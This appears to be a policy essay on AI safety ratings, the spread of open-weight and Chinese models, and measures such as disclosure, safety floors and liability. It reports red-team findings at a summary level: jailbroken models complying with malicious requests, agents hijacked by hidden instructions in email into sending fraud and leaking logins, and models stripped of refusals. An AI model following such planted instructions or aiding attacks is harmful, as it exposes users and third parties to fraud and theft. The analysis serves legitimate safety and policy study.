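Governments also keep people away from low-rated models. Australia, Germany and the United States have sought to limit the use of DeepSeek over alleged security risks. People in those countries usually have other good models available, so the restrictions hurt them less than a ban on American services hurts users in Belarus.

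### Accepting the risk

Some adopters prefer a lower-rated model even though they could use a better-rated one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. It also describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. Mozilla has long campaigned for open software and picked appealing cases, but a chatbot hosted overseas wouldn't meet either need, even if it had a high safety rating.

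Such needs don't explain most of the recent growth in open-weight models. On OpenRouter, these models' share of tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the last full week of November 2026. Most of these customers send their text to a company that hosts the model, so they don't get the privacy of running it themselves, but they do save money. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending, which implies that their tokens cost roughly ten times as much on average.

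OpenRouter attributes the shift to open-weight models becoming good enough to work as agents. Mozilla reports that the best open model scored only three points below the best closed model on a general ability index and cost 60% as much.

Another platform shows a similar trend. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens on a service run by Vercel, a cloud company for web developers, in August 2026. Neither figure shows how many banks or hospitals use these models, or what they use them for.

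Scientists have a particular reason to want control over the models they use, because they can archive an open-weight model and rerun a study years later. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles to identify the models researchers used. Of the papers from the first half of 2026 that used only one model family, 44.0% used an open-weight family.

Use of Chinese open-weight models varied widely with where the researchers worked. After adjusting for other factors, Dunivin found that 37.1% of papers with authors at Chinese institutions used one, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. For other open-weight models, the figures were 15.0% and 18.5%. If scientists chose open weights mainly to make their work repeatable, their choice should depend less on country. Access, language and habit probably matter too.

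The low price of an open-weight model doesn't cover all the work of protecting it. A closed model's developer can run filters on its own servers and update them for every customer at once. A deployer that hosts an open-weight model has to pay for the servers and decide whether to add filters, check the output and install updates.

If good filtering and checking cost $2,000 a month, the firm in the earlier example that saves over $14,000 by using V4 Flash could pay for them and still save money. The clinic saves less than $15, so it would do better to buy the protected model. If it uses V4 Flash anyway, it will probably do so without filtering or checking. The same open-weight model could then be fairly safe at a large firm and dangerous at a small one.

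### Use of Chinese models after the US evaluations

CAISI's reports offer one of the few chances to compare a government's safety findings with how much people used the models. The table covers the main evaluations up to July 2026.

| Model | Published | Findings on safeguards | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | September 2025 | Complied with 94% of malicious requests when tricked | Downloads of all DeepSeek models up nearly 1,000% since January 2025 |
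| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Not covered | One-tenth of DeepSeek R1's downloads in the first month |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Not covered | No figure |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Mixed | No figure |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Did not block offensive hacking tasks | No figure |

The increase of nearly 1,000% happened before CAISI published its report, so it isn't evidence that people ignored the warning. The report on Kimi K2 Thinking can't have caused that model's slow start either, because CAISI counted downloads over the month after the model came out and released its evaluation only after that month had ended. The comparison shows that ability alone doesn't make a model popular, since K2 Thinking did better than DeepSeek R1 on all of CAISI's ability tests.

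Chinese models kept spreading after September 2025. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 open models from the sharing site Hugging Face. Chinese models' lead over American ones grew from 23 million downloads in August 2025 to 428 million in March 2026. But most of the Chinese total came from Alibaba's Qwen, which the September report had not evaluated. Downloads are also a rough measure of use, because automated systems download the same model repeatedly and a large company may download it once to serve millions of people.

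DeepSeek's later V3.2 model had far fewer downloads than is typical for a model of its size. CAISI's September report could have deterred some adopters, but Z.ai's GLM 4.7, which the report didn't cover, also fell well short. On OpenRouter, however, DeepSeek models held the top two places for five weeks running in October and November 2026, and Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens processed in one week, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

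These adopters may not have disagreed with CAISI's findings. A firm that uses DeepSeek to sort product reviews is at little risk if jailbreaks can make the model help criminals. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, links the worldwide spread of Chinese models to their low prices and open weights.

Some foreign buyers may also distrust CAISI, because a government that promotes its own country's AI has an interest in poor results for Chinese models. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In later reports, however, CAISI was less one-sided and acknowledged where a Chinese model was cheaper or more secure than its rivals.

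In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, none of the publicly known attacks hijacked the model while it worked as an agent. It resisted CAISI's own attacks longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as closed American models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but never refused the hacking tasks that testers gave it to carry out as an agent. An office worried about hijacked agents and a government worried about hackers could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same report.

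Researchers could look for an effect by comparing how weekly use of GLM-5.2 changed after the report with how use of a similar model that CAISI had not evaluated changed over the same period. But Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only about three weeks before the report, and use of a new model is usually still changing at that stage.

### People who want weak safeguards

A public ranking may tell people who want to do harm which model is easiest to misuse, though many of them can already find out. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, identified 3,471 models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed the built-in refusals. It also found 8,164 repackaged copies, and deleting an original does little once other people have copied it.

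The researchers also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended these models. They classed 25% as explicitly malicious, and the rest could serve both honest and harmful purposes. This count doesn't show how many people use the applications. They averaged only about seven "stars", which users give to projects they like or want to find again, so many probably have small audiences, though one capable attacker can still do a lot of damage.

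More than half of the altered models came from Western originals, including models by Meta and Google, whose grades don't cover the altered copies.

No one knows how many people choose a model in order to do harm, and app data can't show how many of Grok's new users did so during the image scandal.

A ranking can also push developers to fix weak products. Suppose there are 100 attackers, and each does 10 units of harm a year with a weak product or 2 with a strong one. Eighty already use the weak product, and a ranking leads five more to switch to it. Harm rises by 5 × 8 = 40 units a year. If embarrassment leads the weak product's developer to improve its safeguards, so that each of the 85 attackers using it does 9.5 units of harm instead of 10, harm falls by 85 × 0.5 = 42.5 units. In this example, a 5% cut in the harm each of them does would outweigh the harm added by the five who switched.

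Repairs of this size are plausible for closed products. According to FAR.AI, every weakness its researchers found belonged to a known type of attack that already has a defence. The developer of a closed product can also repair it for all users at once. An open-weight developer can improve only its next model, because people who have downloaded the old one can keep using it.

Each attacker may also be able to do more harm. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to break into. But the gap between open and closed models is shrinking. In *Import AI 465*,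 Clark (2026) quotes UK AISI's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking skills may become available without the same safeguards.

### Who bears the harm

When a model fails, its adopter often bears only part of the damage. In CAISI's simulated tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. Hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran harmful software and gave away login details.

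Suppose a travel agency uses such an agent to read its mail, and a message with hidden instructions takes over the agent. The agency may lose control of its accounts. Its customers may have their passport numbers stolen, although they didn't know which model the agency used. People who have never dealt with the agency may receive fraudulent emails in its name and lose money.

Only the agency could have prevented this by choosing another model. According to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), 17.8% of the world's working-age people used AI in the first quarter of 2026. The other 82.2% couldn't protect themselves by choosing a better-rated model, but AI-written fraud can still reach them.

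People who only chat with a model are more likely to bear the harm themselves, for example when they follow bad medical advice. They may also come to believe falsehoods. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as US models. The language a person uses can matter as much as the model. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic.

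### How a small group can account for most of the harm

If most people leave a low-rated model, the few who stay can still cause most of the harm. Suppose model B causes r times as much harm per unit of exposure as model A, and B's users have a share s of all exposure. B's share of total harm is then

r × s ÷ (r × s + 1 − s).

If r is 5, as in the earlier example of models A and B, B's users account for half the harm when they have one-sixth of the exposure. If r is 12, they account for half the harm with only one-thirteenth of the exposure. CAISI's twelvefold difference in hijacking would justify an r of 12 only if attackers targeted both models equally often and each successful attack did the same damage.

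Suppose there are 1,000 adopters, 960 with an exposure of 1 and 40 with an exposure of 25. Half of each group uses model A, which has a harm rate of 1%, and half uses model B, which has a harm rate of 5%. After a rating comes out, 400 of the low-exposure adopters move from B to A. None of the high-exposure adopters switch.

| | B's users | Harm from A | Harm from B | B's share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
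| Before the rating | 500 | 9.8 | 49 | 83% |
| After the rating | 100 | 13.8 | 29 | 68% |
| After the rating, if B's harm rate doubles | 100 | 13.8 | 58 | 81% |

The rating cuts the number of people using B by 80% but the harm from B by only 41%. B's remaining users are a tenth of all adopters and account for two-thirds of total harm. If B's harm rate doubles because its next version is better at hacking, total harm rises to 71.8, more than the 58.8 before anyone switched.

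Adopters with high exposure may stay with B because it refuses fewer requests, or because it saves a lot of money for a firm with thousands of agents.

Such savings may already be affecting the market. In November 2026, agents accounted for 79% of the tokens on OpenRouter, up from 19% in December 2025. In October, 80% of agents' requests used software tools, compared with 1% of people's requests. A model that can send emails or delete files usually carries more risk than one that only answers questions. Much of the growth in agents' work went to open-weight models, which did far worse than closed ones on Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions.

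Token counts overstate agents' share of use because agents reread the same text many times. Agents made only 21% of requests in November. Open-weight models also differ considerably in how well they resist hijacking, as GLM-5.2's results show. But agent use has become much more sensitive to cost than human use, or at least much cheaper to serve. On OpenRouter, the average price per million tokens fell from $1.00 in early January to $0.12 by the second week of November for agents, and from $0.82 to $0.41 for people.

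## What else changes where the risk falls

A rating alone does little for people who never see it, can't get a better model or want a risky one. Other measures could reach some of them. Apart from the restaurant studies below, there is little direct evidence on how well these measures work, so most of the table is inference.

| Measure | Whom it could reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory display | People who would use a score if they saw it while choosing | Testing every product |
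| Safety floor | Everyone who uses a covered model, and people whom its users could harm | Higher prices and fewer models |
| Liability | Customers of deployers, and victims who can bring a claim | Higher fees and less use of AI |
| Safe default | People who keep whatever they are given | Refusals that hinder skilled users |
| Subsidised access | People who can't pay for a better model | Public money, partly spent on people who would have paid anyway |
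| Score weighted by use | Regulators deciding where to act | Collecting private usage records |

### Putting the score in the window

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television channel broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a card in the window showing their hygiene grade. Inspectors had scored kitchens for years, but customers had not seen the results. Inspectors began issuing the cards in January 1998, and each city in the county decided when to require restaurants to display them.

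Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that the hygiene grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score before the cards, but afterwards an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%, more than customers switching to cleaner restaurants could explain, so Jin and Leslie concluded that kitchens had become cleaner.

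Nearly 30 places around the world later adopted restaurant grading, and officials or commentators cited the health result in 61% of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. But Ho and colleagues also found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state a few years before the cards. Its main source seems to have been a single egg ranch. Illness was already falling when the cards arrived, and it fell just as much in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

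| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if it had introduced cards in 1998. They found the same apparent effect, although no county there had changed its grading. When they compared Los Angeles with these neighbours and let foodborne and other digestive illnesses follow separate trends, the benefit disappeared.

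In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. They confirmed that admissions had fallen more in Los Angeles than in central and northern California, but found no significant difference from the rest of the south. They suggested that the cards might have helped neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, so people eating out across county lines could hardly explain such a widespread drop. Inspectors also needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually. For these reasons, the outbreak is the more convincing explanation.

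Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which still stand. But scores can also rise because inspectors become more lenient, and the hospital figures were Jin and Leslie's main evidence against that, so it is less certain that the cards made kitchens cleaner.

Other restaurant studies support showing people scores as they choose. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project with the city of San Francisco and the review site Yelp, which posted restaurants' hygiene scores. Posting the scores cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants with an alert were less likely to get a second one. The study measured intentions and inspections but did not measure illness.

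Making disclosure compulsory may matter because good sellers don't always disclose voluntarily. *Incomplete Disclosure* examines a voluntary grading system in which some of the best A-rated restaurants did not show their grade, while weaker As and stronger Bs did. The researchers think the best restaurants withheld their grade to show that they didn't need it. A customer who took a missing grade as a bad sign would have avoided some of the cleanest kitchens. In Los Angeles, compulsory and voluntary display had almost the same effect on hygiene scores, but restaurants there may have expected display to become compulsory soon.

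A law could similarly require app stores to show a safety grade beside each chatbot's download button. Testing would cost money. New York City set aside $3.2 million to introduce restaurant grading, which raised its food-safety budget by about 19%. AI testers would also have to repeat the work for every new version.

### Raising the worst products

A minimum safety standard protects people who never look at a grade. FAR.AI has proposed one for resistance to attacks, called the Minimal Standard. A model that fails it is vulnerable to attacks that its competitors have learned to stop. FAR.AI plans to raise the standard as attacks and defences improve.

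The worst products are currently far behind the best. FAR.AI looked for reusable attacks that worked on more than three-quarters of harmful requests in a given area, such as biology or hacking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of finding one that worked on Grok 4.5 in every area at $58. FAR.AI found none for the two strongest models and estimated that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. A floor would therefore also affect attackers by taking away their cheapest option.

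In the earlier example of models A and B, total harm fell from 8.4 before the rating to 7.2 after 30 low-exposure adopters moved to A. If a floor instead made B's developer cut the model's harm rate from 5% to 2%, total harm would fall to 140 × 0.01 + 140 × 0.02 = 4.2, even without anyone switching models.

The developer may pass on the cost of meeting the floor, and some of B's users may then switch to an open-weight model that the rule doesn't cover. If that model has a harm rate of 10%, the floor reduces harm as long as the users who switch account for less than three-eighths of B's exposure. A few heavy users of agents could account for more than that, and the floor would then increase harm.

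Applying the floor to open-weight models as well would help only partly, because users can remove a model's refusals or keep an older version.

A badly designed floor could also make models refuse too much. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers publish both how well their safeguards stop harmful requests and how often they block harmless ones. It also recommends stricter safeguards for models that could give more help with biological misuse, which would spare developers of weaker models some of the cost.

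### Disclosure laws and the power to block

The main US state laws on advanced AI, in California, New York and Illinois, mostly require disclosure. They centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank AEI. California's is in force, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. These laws give raters more evidence, but a developer can publish everything they require and still sell a model with a poor score.

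Proposals in Congress have become stronger in recent months. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), relied on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws.

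As of 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three major bills would let the government block dangerous models: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, so the government already seems to have some control over releases without a licensing law. But companies can't rely on an informal practice as they can on a published rule, and a later administration could drop it.

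A power to block models would protect people who ignore ratings only if the regulator used it. The regulator would also need to decide how bad a model must be before blocking it, which is the same problem as setting a floor. A published safety score could help the regulator choose which models to examine first.

### Should the developer or the deployer be responsible?

A rule can apply to the company that develops an AI model, to the deployers that build products with it, or to both. Two economic models predict different outcomes when only deployers have to meet a standard.

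In Tsoy's model, one developer supplies several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use the same chatbot. The developer first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates its fee, adds safety training of its own and competes for customers. When the chatbot gives bad advice, the agency suffers reputational damage or a fine. The developer bears no direct loss, but it can charge more for a safer model.

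Each agency has a level of safety worth paying for, and if the developer provides less, the agency makes up the difference. Competition generally leads agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because part of each agency's gain comes at its rivals' expense.

The developer may do too little training because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose it has half the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, and that four times as much training by the developer is worth only twice as much to the agencies. If the agencies also do their own training, Tsoy's formulas imply that the developer does only a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. All the agencies would gain if they paid it to do more, but each negotiates separately.

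The finished chatbots are just as safe in this example because the agencies make up the difference, but the industry pays more because each agency repeats work the developer could have done once. A moderate floor for the developer would therefore save money without making the chatbots safer. A floor above the agencies' own target would make them safer. If it were very strict, though, it could drive the developer out of the market or lead agencies to stop using AI.

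Tsoy also considers making the developer liable for accidents. Suppose the agencies expect to pay $100,000 a year in damages, and a new law makes the developer pay half. In Tsoy's model, the developer raises its fees by $50,000 a year, and safety stays the same. Liability that adds to the total bill can increase safety training if training prevents most accidents. If training prevents few accidents, the extra cost mostly makes AI less profitable, and investment in safety may fall.

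These results concern frequent, limited errors that more training can reduce. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. Liability would probably work less well for those, because a company can't pay for damage worth more than everything it owns. The threat of a lawsuit is also a weak deterrent if victims can't tell which model harmed them.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how a weak rule for deployers alone can make products less safe. In their simplest model, the developer brings the technology to a safety level p and one deployer raises it to s. Revenue rises with s, and the two companies agree in advance how to share it. If they share it equally and the other values are set to 1, their profits are

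developer: s/2 − p²

deployer: s/2 − (s − p)².

The table applies these formulas to different rules.

| Rule | p | s | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Deployer must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Deployer must reach 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and deployer 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the deployer adds 0.25 to the product's safety whatever the developer has done. If the developer adds less, the product is less safe and earns less, so the developer has a reason to contribute. Once the law requires the deployer to bring safety up to 0.4, the developer can add nothing and the product will still reach that level. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the deployer loses most of its profit.

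A stricter rule for the deployer makes the product safer but leaves the deployer with no profit. With suitable minimum safety requirements for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. The companies could not have reached this result through a simple promise, because the deployer would have gained by doing less once the developer had finished its share.

The two models give different results for weak rules on deployers mainly because their assumptions about costs and timing differ. In Tsoy's model, each extra unit of training costs the same but helps less than the one before, so deployers aim for a fixed level and fill any gap even without a law. Laufer and colleagues assume that each further improvement costs the deployer more but earns the same, so the deployer adds a fixed amount and fills a gap only if the law requires it. Tsoy's developer also negotiates its fees after the safety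 training, so it earns less if it has neglected safety, whereas in the other model the companies have already agreed how to share the revenue.

A small firm that pays the list price for a finished model is closer to Tsoy's case, while a large firm that signs a long contract covering future models may be closer to the other one. Both cases come from theoretical models, which researchers could test by checking whether developers cut their safety work after a law that applies only to deployers takes effect. Until then, rules for both developers and deployers look safer than a weak rule for deployers alone.

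### Safer defaults

Many people keep whatever they already have. More than half of the people who got the 2012 Medicare letter stayed in their low-rated plan, and DeepSeek is popular in many places where it comes installed on phones. If phone makers, schools and employers installed a better-rated chatbot, they could reach people who will never look up a score. This evidence is indirect because neither case tested whether a safer default reduces harm.

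The strongest objection is that whoever sets the default may choose a model that suits their own interests. A phone maker may prefer a business partner's chatbot, and a cloud company may prefer the models it sells directly. A single default for millions of people would also expose many users to any weakness the rater had missed.

Strict default settings would frustrate some experts, who might move to a model with fewer safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard* suggests loosening the restrictions for vetted researchers and using other kinds of oversight instead. It also recommends assessing each major version of a service separately, because the same model can have different safeguards on different platforms.

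### Paying for safer models

A subsidy could help people who would choose a safer model if they could afford it. In the earlier example, a clinic would pay about $175 a year more for GPT-5.4 mini than for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Covering the difference for 1,000 clinics would cost $175,000. If 600 of them would have bought the more expensive model anyway and the other 400 all switch, the subsidy costs about $440 for each clinic that switches. That could still be good value if the clinics let the model handle prescriptions and GPT-5.4 mini is safer for that task.

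The refrigerator study gives some support for subsidies, since poorer buyers responded more than richer ones to rebates on certified models. But cheaper AI may lead people to use AI for more tasks, whereas a household that gets a refrigerator rebate needs a refrigerator anyway. A subsidy also can't help people in countries where the better model isn't available, and people who want weak safeguards won't take it.

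A government could subsidise safety training instead. In Tsoy's model, paying deployers to do more of it makes products safer if they already do some themselves. If the developer does all of it, the subsidy has to go to the developer. A government would therefore need to know who does the training before deciding whom to pay.

### Counting how much and where a model is used

An ordinary score treats every use alike. A rater could instead weight each result by the share of exposure it represents:

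weighted harm rate = sum of (share of exposure × harm rate in that use).

Suppose a developer offers a filtered chatbot with a harm rate of 1% and an unfiltered service for agents with a rate of 8%. If the chatbot accounts for 90% of exposure, the weighted rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%. If the agent service grows to half of all exposure, the weighted rate rises to 4.5%, although neither product has changed. A regulator could then see that risk was growing and that better safeguards for agents would reduce it most.

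The weighted rate is less useful to someone choosing a model. A clinic, for example, needs the separate result for prescriptions. Similarly, air-conditioner buyers made better choices with local running costs than with national averages.

The strongest objection to weighting is that it could reward developers for turning away risky customers, as hospital report cards could reward hospitals for turning away risky patients. In the example, the developer could lower its weighted rate by dropping customers who use agents for risky work, even if those customers moved to a worse model.

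Developers and deployers hold most of the records needed for the weights, but publishing those records could reveal their customers' business. They could instead report broad categories of use to a regulator in confidence, including what agents may do without human approval.
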